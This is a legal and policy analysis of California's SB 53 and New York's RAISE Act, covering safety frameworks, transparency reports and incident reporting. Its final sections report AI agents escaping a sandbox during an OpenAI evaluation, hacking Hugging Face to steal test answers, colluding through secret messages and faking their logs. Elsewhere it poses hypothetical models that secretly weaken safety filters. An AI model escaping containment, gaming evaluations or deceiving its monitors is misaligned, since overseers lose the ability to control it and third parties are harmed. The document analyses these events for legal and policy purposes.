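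OpenAI said it was confident it had complied with the law. Nolan reported that the company called the framework's wording "ambiguous" and said the extra safeguards apply only when a model has both high cyber capability and long-range autonomy, the ability to work independently over long periods. OpenAI had explained this reading in the safety report that accompanied the model. Its tests suggested that GPT-5.3-Codex lacked long-range autonomy, and internal experts, including the Safety Advisory Group, agreed.

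OpenAI also acknowledged that it could not definitively measure long-range autonomy and was relying on indirect tests. The Midas Project replied that an earlier, less advanced OpenAI model had already led global benchmarks for completing tasks autonomously. It added that if the wording was unclear, OpenAI should have clarified it before releasing the model. Nathan Calvin, general counsel of the advocacy group Encode, read the documents and did not find them ambiguous.

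California's Attorney General would neither confirm nor deny an investigation. No lawsuit, settlement or official finding appears to have become public by December 2026.

A court hearing such a case would first have to decide what the framework meant, and SB 53 provides no rule for doing so. In contract disputes, judges often read unclear wording against the party that wrote it, but a framework is not a contract, and judges are reluctant to impose penalties under unclear rules. If the court rejected OpenAI's reading, the company's sincere belief in that reading would help it defend its public statements about compliance but would not excuse the missing safeguards.

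If OpenAI's clarification in the safety report narrowed the circumstances in which the safeguards apply, it looks like a material modification of the framework, and OpenAI had 30 days to publish the modified framework and a justification. A passage in a report about one model probably would not meet that requirement. If the clarification only explained what the framework had always meant, OpenAI did not have to do anything more.

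Tyler Johnston, the founder of the Midas Project, said the law requires little more than adopting a safety plan of the company's choice and being honest about it. Yet OpenAI faced this complaint because its plan was specific enough to support one. If the framework had promised only "appropriate safeguards" at the high level, the Midas Project would have had a much weaker basis for a complaint.

### Anthropic's rewritten policy

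When SB 53 took effect, Anthropic had two safety documents, a Responsible Scaling Policy dating from 2023 and a Frontier Compliance Framework published on 19 December 2025. According to Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Reveals California AI Safety Law Compliance Plan* (2025), Anthropic was the first major AI company to set out how it would comply with the law. Anthropic said the newer document would serve as its framework under SB 53 and the Responsible Scaling Policy would remain voluntary.

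The older policy defined levels of capability and the protections that each level required. It also contained Anthropic's best-known promise, which was to pause development and deployment if it could not put adequate protections in place before a model reached the next level. On 24 February 2026, Anthropic released version 3.0, which removed its commitments to pause unilaterally. GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* summarises the company's main reason as a collective action problem: the level of catastrophic risk depends on what every frontier developer does, and a company that slows down alone would fall behind.

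If the Frontier Compliance Framework is Anthropic's only statutory framework, SB 53 imposed no requirements on the company's rewrite of its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), which calls itself a "voluntary framework" in its opening lines. The Attorney General could still argue that the policy counts, because it fits SB 53's definition of a framework. But the law is probably better read as letting a developer comply with one document that covers all ten matters and keep other documents outside the law's reach. Otherwise, a company would take on legal liability whenever it wrote down a promise that the law did not require, and might stop writing such promises.

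The answer would hardly change if the Responsible Scaling Policy were the statutory framework. Anthropic would have had to publish the new version and a justification within 30 days, and it did release the new policy with a long explanation. SB 53 allows a developer to withdraw a promise to pause if it does so publicly and gives a reason.

When it introduced the compliance framework, Anthropic said the law ensured companies' transparency practices "can't be abandoned quietly later". That is true of the document a company chooses as its statutory framework, though the company can still abandon those practices openly. Two months later, Anthropic openly gave up its most prominent safety promise, in a document it had already placed outside the law.

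Some of Anthropic's voluntary commitments may now be legally enforceable. Zhu found that when Anthropic released version 3.0 of its Responsible Scaling Policy, it moved the commitments on security audits to a compliance document. If that document is the Frontier Compliance Framework, the Attorney General can enforce them. The false-statement rule covers both documents, so if Anthropic claimed to be following the voluntary policy when it wasn't, it could be making a misleading statement about how it manages catastrophic risk.

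Anthropic has continued to revise both texts. Its *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) took effect on 8 July. The compliance framework had gone through four versions by July. Its changelog lists the changes in each, but Zhu found that Anthropic had withdrawn the three earlier versions from the website where it publishes the framework. SB 53 does not appear to forbid this. It requires a developer to publish a modified framework but has no provision on keeping old ones available, and its five-year retention rule covers only redacted information. A reader who wants to know whether a model released in February followed the framework then in force may no longer be able to find that version.

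OpenAI published a second document, its Frontier Governance Framework, thirteen months after version 2 of its Preparedness Framework. If OpenAI treats the newer document as its statutory framework, a complaint like the one about GPT-5.3-Codex would have to be based on that document instead.

### How much companies tell readers about their changes

Zhu measured how well developers explain revisions to their safety policies, including policies they have not designated under SB 53, such as Anthropic's voluntary one. Zhu collected 43 versions from twelve developers and traced 710 commitments through twelve revisions by seven of them. For each material change, Zhu checked whether someone who read only the company's own account of the revision would learn that the commitment had changed, and in which direction.

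Companies had published some account of eight of the revisions. Those eight contained 392 material changes, and for 64 percent of them the reader could not have learned both facts from the company's account. In about half of those cases, the company had mentioned the general type of commitment but not the direction or substance of the change. In the rest, which made up 30 percent of all the changes, it had not mentioned the subject at all. Anthropic's version 3.0 was close to the average. The company's account discussed the pause commitments at length, but it did not fully identify 58 of the 86 material changes and left out 27 entirely.

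Across all twelve revisions, 75 percent of the changes to existing commitments loosened them by weakening a commitment, removing it or moving it to another document. Companies' accounts of their revisions did not fully identify 70 percent of these changes, compared with 52 percent of the changes that strengthened a commitment. Google DeepMind's threshold for research and development once included the example of doubling the 2020 to 2024 rates. Version 3.0 dropped both the figure and the dates, while the company announced that it had "sharpened" its capability levels.

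The 30-day duty has had no visible effect so far. The share of changes that companies failed to identify fully was 60 percent in the three revisions completed before SB 53 took effect and 67 percent in the five completed afterwards, but eight revisions are too few to say whether the law made a difference.

There are other reasons to be cautious about the figures. Zhu was the only human who classified the changes, and used several versions of Claude, which is made by Anthropic, one of the companies in the study. Other Claude models that rechecked a sample largely agreed on whether a commitment had become weaker, but agreed less on whether a company had announced a change fully or only in part. The totals also leave out five revisions for which Anthropic published a redline, a marked-up copy showing every edit. Including them would make Anthropic look more open.

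According to Zhu, the gap exists because a justification gives the reasons for a change to a framework without describing the change itself. A company can honestly write that it has made its safeguards "more flexible" and leave readers to compare two long documents themselves. Zhu proposes requiring developers to list each material change and its direction, which would take little work because a company already knows what it has edited.

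xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, published no account of any of its four revisions in the study. The most recent, in June 2026, made 44 material changes, 24 of which weakened, removed or moved a commitment. Zhu does not accuse the company of breaking the law, and SB 53 requires a justification only if the document is xAI's statutory framework. If it is, a missing justification would be much easier for the Attorney General to prove than a disputed reading of the framework itself.

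## Releasing a model and reporting on models used only inside the company

A company can publish California's transparency report and release the model at the same time, because the report is due "before, or concurrently with" deployment. The New York State Senate text also allows this, although Infobae describes New York's report as due before the launch.

A company must publish the report by the time the first outside customer gets the model, even if it starts with only a dozen selected customers and plans a general release later. If it gave those customers access at 9 a.m. and posted the report at noon, it would be in breach for three hours.

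OpenAI, for example, published its *Safety overview* (2026) for GPT-6 Astra on 3 September, the day it released the model. The overview described Astra as the company's first model to reach the Critical level for cybersecurity under its Preparedness Framework. With the right tools and access, Astra can find unknown security flaws in many well-protected systems and work out how to exploit them, without a person guiding each step. SB 53 did not require OpenAI to publish the Critical rating any earlier.

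### What the report must contain

Every frontier developer must publish:

- the address of its website and a way for a person to contact it;
- the model's release date;
- the languages and the types of output, such as text or images, that the model supports;
- the model's intended uses and any general restrictions or conditions on its use.

A large frontier developer must add summaries of:

- the assessments of catastrophic risk that it carried out under its framework;
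- the results of those assessments;
- the extent to which outside evaluators took part;
- the other steps it took to meet the framework's requirements for this model.

The required contents are the same in both states, according to Morrison Foerster. A smaller developer, which must publish only the first list, could comply with a page saying that its model supports English and Spanish and produces text, even if it believed the model gives expert help with nerve agents.

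Large developers have to provide only summaries of their assessments, so they can withhold the test questions and detailed data. They also have to summarize only the assessments made under their framework. If the framework doesn't require a test for some danger, the report doesn't have to mention that danger.

Most large developers already publish a system card or model card with each model, describing how they tested it and how it behaved. Under both laws, a company can use this card instead of writing a separate document, as long as the card contains the required information.

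### Claude Opus 5's card against the list

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5 carries the date 24 July. A reader who looked only at its cover and the opening description of the model would find some of the basic items:

| Required of every developer | On the cover or in the opening description |
|---|---|
| Website | Yes, anthropic.com |
| Way to contact the developer | No |
| Release date | In part: the cover has a date but no label tying it to the model's release |
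| Languages | No |
| Types of output | No, though Anthropic calls Opus 5 a large language model |
| Intended uses | In part: Anthropic names coding, computer use and long knowledge-work tasks as areas of improvement |
| Restrictions on use | No |

A developer may put these facts anywhere in the card, so leaving them off the front pages breaks no rule. The partial answers raise small legal questions. A list of a model's strengths doesn't quite state its intended uses, although a court would be unlikely to punish a company for the difference.

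The four items that only large developers must report matter more. For catastrophic risk assessments, Anthropic describes evaluations it carried out before deployment under its Responsible Scaling Policy. But SB 53 requires a summary of assessments made under the company's designated framework, which is a separate document called the Frontier Compliance Framework. The card therefore meets the requirement only if the same tests serve both documents. Otherwise, Anthropic described these evaluations voluntarily and still had to summarize the ones made under the Frontier Compliance Framework.

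Anthropic reports its results for Opus 5 partly by comparing it with Claude Fable 5, then its most capable model on general release. Anthropic had judged Fable 5 to pose very low alignment risk (the risk that a model acts against its developer's intentions). It found that Opus 5 was no more capable overall and had no new concerning alignment properties. This summarizes a result, but readers who want the evidence behind "very low" have to turn to what Anthropic published about Fable 5.

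The law requires a company to state how far outside evaluators were involved, but not what they concluded. A developer could write that one organisation had tested its model for two weeks and leave out that the testers were alarmed, as long as the omission didn't make the statement misleading. Anthropic's later card for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 goes further than the law requires, reporting that testing by METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI models, produced findings consistent with Anthropic's own assessment.

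The last item, other steps taken under the framework, depends on what the company promised. If its framework requires a committee to review every release, the report should summarise that review.

Neither law required Anthropic to describe Opus 5's gains in mathematics and scientific reasoning. It is harder to tell whether the cyber results in the later card were required. Anthropic names several tests, including ExploitBench and ExploitGym, and ranks the new models against older ones. It had to summarize those results if its framework requires the tests, because the definition of catastrophic risk includes some cyberattacks. It probably didn't have to name the tests or rank the models.

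Companies also change their cards after release. On 22 September 2026, nineteen days after Astra came out, OpenAI corrected the model's scores on HealthBench, a test of answers to medical questions, because it had misconfigured the earlier evaluation. The same day it added an appendix on two further models, GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna. An appendix can serve as a transparency report if it is online by the time the new model reaches a customer. Neither law has a procedure for correcting a report or requires a company to log its corrections, as OpenAI did. The ban on false statements about catastrophic risk doesn't cover a wrong medical score, but it could cover a wrong score on a bioweapons test, unless the company had acted reasonably and in good faith.

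### A release on day 0

Suppose a large developer plans to release a model on 1 March 2027 (day 0). It finished its assessments 40 days earlier, and its report understates how much the model could help someone make a biological weapon. The table compares the current laws with a hypothetical 30-day review period. Under that review, the developer must send an authority its report and the assessments behind it, and the authority may stop the release.

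| Day | Under SB 53 and the RAISE Act | Under a 30-day review period |
|---|---|---|
| −40 (20 January) | The company and any outside testers know the results. Only the company can stop the release. | The same. |
| −30 (30 January) | The company owes the state nothing about the release. | The authority receives the report and assessments and can object from now on. |
| −10 (19 February) | A safety employee who notices the error can tell California's Attorney General, who can investigate but has no power under SB 53 to stop the release. | Officials who have noticed the error can object, and the company must wait. |
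| 0 (1 March) | The company publishes the report and releases the model. Officials, rivals and the public can read the report for the first time. | The company publishes and releases, unless the authority has objected. |
| +14 (15 March) | Outside researchers find the error. The company can withdraw the model, and the Attorney General can prepare a lawsuit. | If officials missed the error, researchers find it now. The authority's time to object has run out. |
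| +60 (30 April) | On New York's current schedule, DIGIT must have the summary of any internal-use assessment that the company finished in January. | The same. |

Under the present laws, officials learn of a danger before release only if the company or an employee tells them. California protects an employee who does so with reasonable cause to believe that the company's activities pose a specific and substantial danger to public health or safety from a catastrophic risk, or that the company has violated SB 53.

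On day 14, the company can switch off access to the model if customers use it on the company's servers. If the company published the weights for anyone to download, copies will remain on other people's machines whatever the company or a court decides.

### Why officials cannot delay a release

The California Legislature gave Cal OES no power to delay or block a model's release. Under SB 53, the office may adopt regulations only about federal incident-reporting rules that companies can follow instead of the state's.

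SB 53 provides for injunctions (court orders to do or stop doing something) only in its part on employees, not for the release of a dangerous model. A safety worker who suffers retaliation can ask a court for an injunction, and the act specifies how long a temporary order lasts.

In New York, DIGIT comes closest to having control over releases through its power to add reporting and publication requirements. It might, for example, require large developers to send it their risk assessments confidentially ten days before each release. A developer could object that the statute lets it publish at the moment of release, and DIGIT could reply that a private filing is separate from publication. Even if DIGIT won that argument, its staff would gain only ten days to read the assessment. Any authority to block the release would have to come from another law.

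### When a changed model needs a new report

A company must also issue a new report when it deploys a "substantially modified" version of an existing frontier model. Neither law defines that phrase. Each large developer must describe in its framework how it decides whether a model has been substantially modified, and it must then apply that test. Smaller frontier developers do not need a framework, so they have only the statute's wording to guide them.

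How often a company has to report can depend on how its framework words the threshold for reporting. Suppose a framework requires a new report when a model's score on a biology test rises by 10 points, and the company releases an update each month that adds 3. If the company compares each version with the previous month's, it never has to report, but if it compares each version with the last one it reported on, it reports at the fourth update, when the total rise reaches 12. Either method is consistent with a framework that specifies only "a rise of 10 points".

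A company can also make a model more dangerous without further training, by letting it run code on the open internet or by removing a filter that blocks questions about pathogens. The statutes define an AI model as an "engineered or machine-based system", which could include the filter. But they identify frontier models by the computing used in training, which suggests that legislators meant only the trained model. A company's framework could resolve this by listing which changes to tools and filters count as changes to the model.

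A company can learn more about a model's risks without changing the model. In the card for Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, Anthropic raised its rating of the risk of catastrophic harm from alignment problems from "very low" to "low". It attributed the change to greater uncertainty after disclosures of incidents involving models' behaviour in cybersecurity evaluations, and it had discussed the matter in a voluntary risk report in August. If Anthropic had reached that view without releasing a new model, it would not have had to publish a new transparency report. It would still have had to stop repeating the old rating, because a company can hardly make a statement in good faith if it no longer believes it.

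### Access that does not count as deployment

A developer deploys a model only when it makes the model available to a third party. Its own employees are not third parties, so it can use a model throughout its business without publishing a report. It is less clear whether a parent or sister company is a third party. Both laws define affiliates for the revenue test, but the definition of "deploy" does not mention them. If a developer gave its model to the 50,000 employees of its parent company, the Attorney General could argue that this was deployment, and the developer could respond that the model had never left the corporate group.

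Giving outsiders access mainly to develop or evaluate the model is not deployment either. Without this exception, a company would have to publish a report on a model before METR or a government laboratory could test it, even though the tests might persuade the company not to release it.

The exception is easy to apply to a laboratory that tests a model for three weeks and reports its findings to the company. A "beta test" with 10,000 paying customers is harder to classify. The company learns from their complaints, but the customers use the model for their own work, and a court would probably treat that as the primary purpose. The same reasoning applies to a restricted release to 50 banks that use a model to find flaws in their own software. The company would probably have to publish a transparency report on that model even though the public can't use it.

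If the company later opens the same model to everyone, it may not owe another report, because the duty applies only to a "new" or substantially modified model and by then the model is arguably neither. But a model that was safe enough for 50 banks to use may be much riskier once millions of strangers can use it. If the first report described use by banks, the company would still have to avoid misleading the public about the wider risk, and its framework might require a new assessment.

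### The internal-use summary

Large developers must send the state a summary of "any assessment of catastrophic risk resulting from internal use" of their frontier models. SB 53 does not define internal use, as Inside Global Tech's *California Governor Signs Landmark AI Safety Legislation* (2025) points out. The more natural meaning is the company's own use of its models, for instance to write its software or run its experiments. The article suggests that the phrase may instead refer to updates or modifications to a model, but that reading fits poorly with the rest of the act, which requires frameworks to deal with internal-use risks such as a model getting around its developer's oversight.

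Because of the word "any", New York's statute requires a summary only of assessments a company has made. It does not itself require the company to make one every quarter, although WRFA described the duty as filing quarterly assessments. An obligation to assess quarterly, if one exists, comes from the company's framework. A developer whose framework promises a yearly assessment might have nothing to summarise in three quarters out of four, and neither text specifies whether it must then file a statement saying so.

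The default schedule is quarterly, and only New York requires the agency to agree to a change. In California, a large developer could tell Cal OES that it would report every six months without getting permission first, though the office could argue that this was unreasonable. In New York, the developer would have to keep reporting quarterly until DIGIT agreed.

According to National Law Review, New York's current guidance requires each summary within 30 days of the end of the calendar quarter. The first full quarter under the RAISE Act ends on 31 March 2027, so its summaries are due by 30 April. A company would have 118 days to report an assessment finished on 2 January but only 30 days for one finished on 31 March.

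### Who may read the summaries

Developers send their California summaries through a secure portal linked from Cal OES's *California Cybersecurity Integration Center* page. An earlier version of SB 53 would have required developers to publish these risk assessments, but late amendments replaced that requirement with confidential summaries, according to staff of the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection. There are good reasons for secrecy, since a summary could reveal an unannounced model or describe a weakness that an attacker could use.

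Both states exempt the summaries from their public records laws, though New York's exemption appears to contain a drafting mistake. It refers to assessments submitted under section 1421 of the General Business Law, but the duty to submit them is in section 1422. A court would probably read the exemption as the Legislature evidently intended, though a journalist could argue that it covers nothing as written.

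The states differ more over sharing summaries within government. DIGIT may send them to other governmental bodies and must consider sending them to New York's Attorney General. Cal OES must limit access to "personnel with a specific need to know the information". SB 53 lists the reports that Cal OES may pass to other parts of government, and the list does not include internal-use summaries. On a strict reading, Cal OES cannot share them, and even California's Attorney General would have to get them from the company.

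That fits poorly with the purpose of SB 53, which Ziosi and colleagues describe as a way of generating evidence about AI risks to inform later policy. The legislators writing that policy may never see the evidence about models used internally, because Cal OES's yearly report to them covers only critical safety incidents. DIGIT's yearly report may include anything the office considers relevant to the safety of frontier models, so it could describe what the summaries show without identifying a company.

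### What the state learns about a model that stays inside

Suppose a large developer finishes training a model on 5 January 2027, uses thousands of copies for its own AI research, and never releases it. The company does not have to publish a transparency report or list its models in its New York disclosure statement. Its framework explains how it manages internal use in general, but the company could have published it before the model existed.

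If the company assesses the risk of this use on 15 January, New York's deadline for the summary is 30 April, 105 days later. If it makes its first assessment in April, the deadline is 30 July, almost seven months after training ended. By then the company may have replaced the model with a stronger one. In California, the wait depends on the company's own schedule.

The state could learn sooner from a separate critical safety incident report, due within days of an incident, or from an employee who warns the Attorney General. Otherwise, the summary is the main source of information, and neither law specifies what it must contain. A transparency report for a chatbot has to list the languages it supports, but a summary about an unreleased model apparently need not name the model or describe its abilities, the number of copies running or the safeguards around them. DIGIT could require these details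 by regulation. Cal OES could ask for them on its portal form, though SB 53 does not clearly empower it to require answers.

Voluntary reports can be quicker and fuller than those the law requires. Anthropic's August 2026 risk report covered events up to 15 July, a gap of about a month. The blogger thezvi, in *Anthropic Risk Report*, thought even that was a long time at the current pace of development. New York's schedule allows a gap up to four times as long, and the public cannot read the resulting reports.

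The research centre at Binghamton University will not close the gap on its own. Engadget's *New York will independently test AI models* notes that the centre can study only what companies disclose publicly and that the RAISE Act does not change this for unreleased models. DIGIT might be able to share an internal-use summary with the centre if a part of the state university counts as a governmental body. The researchers would then have the company's description of its own assessment, but they would still need the company's permission to test the model.

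## Reporting a critical safety incident

A frontier developer must report a critical safety incident to the state within days, but many things that can go wrong at an AI company do not count as one. California and New York define the term identically. Arnold and Llerena (2026) note in *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory* that a similar Illinois law, SB 315, uses the same definition.

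### The four kinds of incident

Any of these events is a critical safety incident:

- Weight theft or tampering: someone accesses, alters or copies out a frontier model's weights without authorisation, and death or bodily injury results.
- Catastrophic harm: a catastrophic risk materialises and causes harm.
- Loss of control: the loss of control of a frontier model causes death or bodily injury.
- Deception of the developer: a frontier model uses deceptive techniques against its developer to subvert the developer's controls or monitoring. It must do so outside an evaluation designed to elicit that behaviour, and in a way that demonstrates materially increased catastrophic risk.

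Neither law requires a company to report the theft of a model's weights as a critical safety incident unless the theft leads to injury. If a foreign intelligence service copied the weights of a company's best model, the company would not yet have to file an incident report with either state. If someone used the stolen copy eight months later in an attack that injured a nurse, the theft would arguably become a critical safety incident, and the company would have to report it once it learned of the connection.

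Where the definition requires bodily injury, it sets no minimum, so an out-of-control model that breaks one person's wrist has caused a reportable incident. Property damage alone counts only above $1 billion. Destroying $900 million of property without hurting anybody would therefore not be reportable unless the model also deceived its developer.

Some deadly events may fall outside the definition too. Suppose a terrorist uses a model's expert advice to make a chemical weapon, and the attack kills 12 people and injures no one else. The model obeyed its user, so nobody lost control of it, and nobody gained unauthorised access to its weights. The developer could argue that no catastrophic risk materialised, because the harm was well below the scale set out in the definition of that term. The Attorney General could answer that the risk was a chemical attack and the attack happened. The developer's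 reading fits the wording better, and Arnold and Llerena also treat this category as requiring harm on that scale.

Neither law defines "loss of control". John Lindsay, who works on security at OpenAI, told a California Assembly hearing on 10 August 2026 that the term has technical and legal meanings (CalMatters, *Assembly Standing Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection*, 2026). He said OpenAI considers whether a model was pursuing the objective it was given and whether people could contain it. An agent that breaks into another company to finish its assigned task might not be out of control under the first test.

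Only the deception category can apply before anyone suffers harm. The model must deceive its developer, so the category excludes a model that lies to a customer about having tested some code, as well as one that openly ignores its developer's instructions. A model would more clearly qualify if, while helping maintain its developer's safety software, it secretly weakened the filter that blocks questions about pathogens and falsified the records that would have revealed the change.

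Public descriptions of the law often leave this category out. The California State Assembly's *Frontier Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Cybersecurity* (2026), the background paper for the August hearing, lists only incidents that result in death, bodily injury or more than $1 billion in damage. A California State Senate press release on SB 53 makes the reporting requirement sound broader than it is, because it gives major cyberattacks and loss of model control as examples of reportable incidents without mentioning that anyone has to be hurt.

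### Three deadlines for one incident

Suppose that over a weekend, operators lose control of a frontier model that runs equipment in a chemical plant, and the resulting leak injures a worker. The developer learns all of this at 09:00 on Monday 1 March 2027. The model is available in both states, so both laws apply.

| Deadline | Who must hear | Rule |
|---|---|---|
| 09:00 on Tuesday 2 March | A suitable authority, such as the police or the fire service | 24 hours in both states, but only if the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious physical injury |
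| 09:00 on Thursday 4 March | DIGIT | 72 hours in New York |
| Tuesday 16 March | Cal OES | 15 days in California |

If the developer reported at each state's deadline, New York would learn of the leak 12 days before California. A company covered by both laws has little reason to delay its California report, since it will already have written one for DIGIT.

The two reporting periods also start at different points. California's runs from the day the developer discovers the incident. Under the New York State Senate (2026) text, the 72 hours start when the developer determines that an incident has occurred, or when it learns enough to establish a reasonable belief that one has. The sensible reading is that the period starts at whichever comes first, because otherwise a company could delay its report by putting off its determination.

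The difference matters when the developer learns the facts gradually. Suppose it knows on Monday morning that the worker fell ill beside the leak, but doctors don't confirm the cause until 10 March. The developer probably has a reasonable belief on Monday, so New York's deadline stays at 4 March. In California, it could argue that it discovered the incident on 10 March, which would give it until 25 March. If it did not hear about the worker until 15:00 on Tuesday 2 March, both reporting periods would start then, because an escape that injures nobody is not a critical safety incident.

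The 24-hour rule is narrower than its wording first suggests, because it applies only once a critical safety incident exists, and most categories of incident require someone to have been hurt. If thieves stole a model's weights and threatened to use them against a hospital the next morning, the rule would not apply despite the imminent danger, because the theft would have injured no one, though any sensible company would call the police anyway.

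An earlier version of SB 53 directed these urgent reports to law enforcement, according to the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection. The final text lets the developer choose any authority appropriate to the incident, including a public safety agency. It also includes the phrase "and as required by law", which a company might read as limiting the duty to cases where another law already requires disclosure. A court would probably reject that reading because it would mean the rule added almost nothing to existing law.

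The laws also leave unclear whether a company that has called the police must still report to the state office, because both make the ordinary deadline "subject to" the 24-hour rule. Doing both is safer. If the urgent call replaced the ordinary report, Cal OES and DIGIT might not be told about the most dangerous incidents.

### What a report contains

Each state's form must have space for the incident's date, the reasons it qualifies as a critical safety incident, a short and plain description, and whether it was associated with the company's internal use of a model. A few sentences would be enough for the chemical leak. Neither statute requires the developer to name the model, explain the cause or describe what it has done to prevent another incident.

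Under both laws, a developer that learns more after filing "may" amend its report but doesn't have to. A company that reported one injured worker and later found that 30 had been injured could leave its report unchanged, unless another rule required a correction. In New York, DIGIT could require updates because its rulemaking power expressly covers information about what happens after an incident, but Cal OES has no such power in California.

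Arnold and Llerena think a useful report would cover how well the company had secured its testing environment, what instructions the model had, how long the company took to notice the problem, whether it had seen similar behaviour before, and how quickly it warned those affected. They argue that officials need investigative powers as well as better reporting forms, since nobody can predict every detail that will matter after a serious event.

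Members of the public may file reports through the same channel. If an AI agent attacks a company's systems, the company could report the attack even if it has never trained a frontier model. But neither office has to review reports from the public.

Unlike SB 53, New York's law does not encourage developers to report incidents involving models below the computing threshold. The omission could matter, since Kyla Guru of Anthropic told the August hearing that a model below the frontier had been involved in one of the company's security incidents.

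### Who learns about an incident

Incident reports are exempt from both states' public records laws. New York's exemption also covers copies that DIGIT sends to other parts of government. But if either state sent a report to a federal agency, federal law would determine whether the agency had to release it. Federal law has its own exemptions for trade secrets and confidential business information.

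New York gives its officials more freedom to share reports than California does. In California, Cal OES and the Attorney General may share them only within state government and with the federal government, and must first "strongly consider" the risks to trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety and national security. New York's DIGIT may send reports to any other governmental entity, which could include Cal OES or perhaps a foreign government's AI institute. It may weigh the same risks but does not have to. It must consider telling New York's Attorney General.

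Neither law provides for sending a report to private companies that might be harmed next. Suppose a developer reports that its model injured patients by exploiting an unknown flaw in software used by 300 hospitals. Officials could probably issue a general warning under other powers, but the incident-reporting provisions do not require it. Arnold and Llerena want governments to have clear authority to warn vulnerable companies and, where appropriate, the public.

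Legislators will learn about safety incidents mainly from yearly reports, which Cal OES must produce from 1 January 2027 and DIGIT from 1 January 2028. Each report must include anonymised and aggregated information about the incidents the office has reviewed since its last report. Under an earlier version of SB 53, the Attorney General would have written California's report. California's report goes to the governor and the Legislature, while New York's goes to the governor, legislative leaders and the senior members of two technology committees. Neither statute expressly requires the office to publish its report, although reports to a legislature usually become public.

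These reports may be hard to write because the laws cover so few developers. If a state receives only one incident report in a year, almost any detail about the incident could identify the company. If it receives none, legislators will not know whether nothing happened or whether companies decided that nothing qualified.

### Complying through a federal rule

A developer may be able to satisfy both states by following a federal rule. The state office must first designate the rule by regulation. The rule's reporting standards must be substantially equivalent to the state's or stricter, and its purpose must be to assess, detect or mitigate catastrophic risk. The developer then declares that it will comply by following the federal rule. If the rule later stops qualifying, the office must revoke the designation.

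A company that chooses the federal route and then breaks the federal rule also violates the state law. The states may designate federal guidance as well as federal legislation, so a state attorney general might be able to enforce guidance that a federal agency could not, against a company that had chosen to follow it.

The federal rule does not have to require reports to the state, so under California's law a developer could report only to the federal government. Cal OES might then never learn of the incident. New York requires the developer to send DIGIT a copy of the federal report at the same time.

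A federal rule might also qualify in one state and not the other. A ten-day deadline would be stricter than California's 15 days, but DIGIT could hardly call it substantially equivalent to New York's 72 hours. The question is hypothetical for now. Mission Local, a San Francisco news site, reported in September 2026 that the United States still had no comprehensive federal AI law.

### The intrusion into Hugging Face

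The most prominent test of the definition came in July 2026, when OpenAI was measuring how well two of its models, the publicly available GPT-5.6 Sol and an unreleased model, could carry out cyberattacks. The company had turned off the safeguards that normally block such attacks and had confined the models to an isolated environment. Without anyone directing them to, agents built on the models got out, reached the internet and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, to find the answers to the cyberattack test.

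Between 9 and 13 July the agents took about 17,600 hacking actions, according to a Politico report quoted in the Assembly's background paper. Hugging Face detected the intrusion and announced it on 16 July. On 21 July OpenAI disclosed that its models were responsible. If the event was a critical safety incident and OpenAI discovered it on 21 July, its report to Cal OES was due on 5 August.

Five days after that date, Jonathan Snow, who runs the homeland security division of Cal OES, appeared at the Assembly hearing. Assemblymember Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who chairs the privacy committee, asked him whether the state's portal had received any reports. Snow did not answer directly. He said his office was working with OpenAI and Anthropic on their incidents and that OpenAI's "did not meet the threshold". He also said the public knew about the incidents because the companies had disclosed them voluntarily.

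Snow did not say which part of the definition the event had failed to meet. In her next question, Bauer-Kahan referred to injury or death to 50 people and a billion dollars in damage, and neither mentioned deception. The omission matters because whether OpenAI had to report depends entirely on the deception category. Arnold and Llerena describe the monetary harm as limited and say there was no physical injury, so the other categories are easy to rule out.

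Cal OES cannot make binding rules about the definition, and the Attorney General or a court could disagree with its view. But a company that relied on the testimony could ask a court to consider that reliance when setting a penalty.

### Did the agents deceive their developer?

In July, Arnold and Llerena thought the agents might have used deceptive techniques against OpenAI. The agents had gotten around its restrictions and then tried to pass its test with stolen answers. But the agents might also have been using every available means to complete the task, and no public information at the time showed whether they had tried to hide their actions.

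Later evidence makes deception much more likely. METR, one of the outside groups that OpenAI allowed to investigate, published its findings in late August, after Snow testified. Mission Local reports that METR found agents leaving secret messages for one another and faking parts of their own activity logs. About 1,200 agents found the message board, and 700 joined the attack. The faked logs could have deceived OpenAI if it relied on them to see what the agents had done, though secret messages between agents do not by themselves deceive a developer.

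The deception must also subvert the developer's controls or monitoring. Breaking out of an isolated environment defeats a control, but an agent can do that without deceiving anyone. The faked logs are better evidence if they hid the agents' conduct from the people or systems monitoring it. If the agents changed the logs only to earn a better score, OpenAI could argue that the agents were cheating on a test, not subverting its oversight. In the lawsuit covered by the Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026), California's Attorney General has since alleged that OpenAI's models try to deceive monitors about their misbehaviour.

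The event took place during an evaluation, but SB 53 excludes only evaluations "designed to elicit this behavior", which means deceiving the developer to subvert its controls. OpenAI's test was meant to measure hacking ability on set tasks. Arnold and Llerena conclude that the event arguably falls outside the exclusion. KQED's *How OpenAI's Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law* reports that SB 53 expressly excludes the kind of evaluation OpenAI was running, but Arnold and Llerena's reading fits the text better.

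They consider the final condition the hardest to meet, because the conduct must demonstrate materially increased catastrophic risk. Almost any improvement in a model's abilities increases the possible harm somewhat. The intrusion caused little damage compared with the deaths or billion-dollar losses described in the statute, and its link to a future catastrophe is uncertain.

The opposing argument is also reasonable. The definition of catastrophic risk expressly covers cyberattacks conducted without meaningful human oversight and models that evade their developer's control, and the agents did both. The condition requires evidence of a greater risk, but the harm itself need not be catastrophic. Hundreds of agents working together against an uninvolved company could be such evidence, especially if their developer had not expected them to be capable of it.

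The word "increased" is also ambiguous, because the law does not say what to compare the risk with. If the baseline is the developer's own earlier assessment, a company that had underestimated its model's danger would have to report an incident, while one that had already rated its model as extremely dangerous might learn nothing new from the same incident and not have to report it. A court could avoid this result by comparing the risk with what a reasonable outsider would have believed beforehand.

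Cal OES's conclusion is therefore defensible, but the case for reporting is stronger than it was on 10 August. The office has not publicly changed its position. It told Mission Local that SB 53 "is not intended to make every cybersecurity incident involving an AI company reportable".

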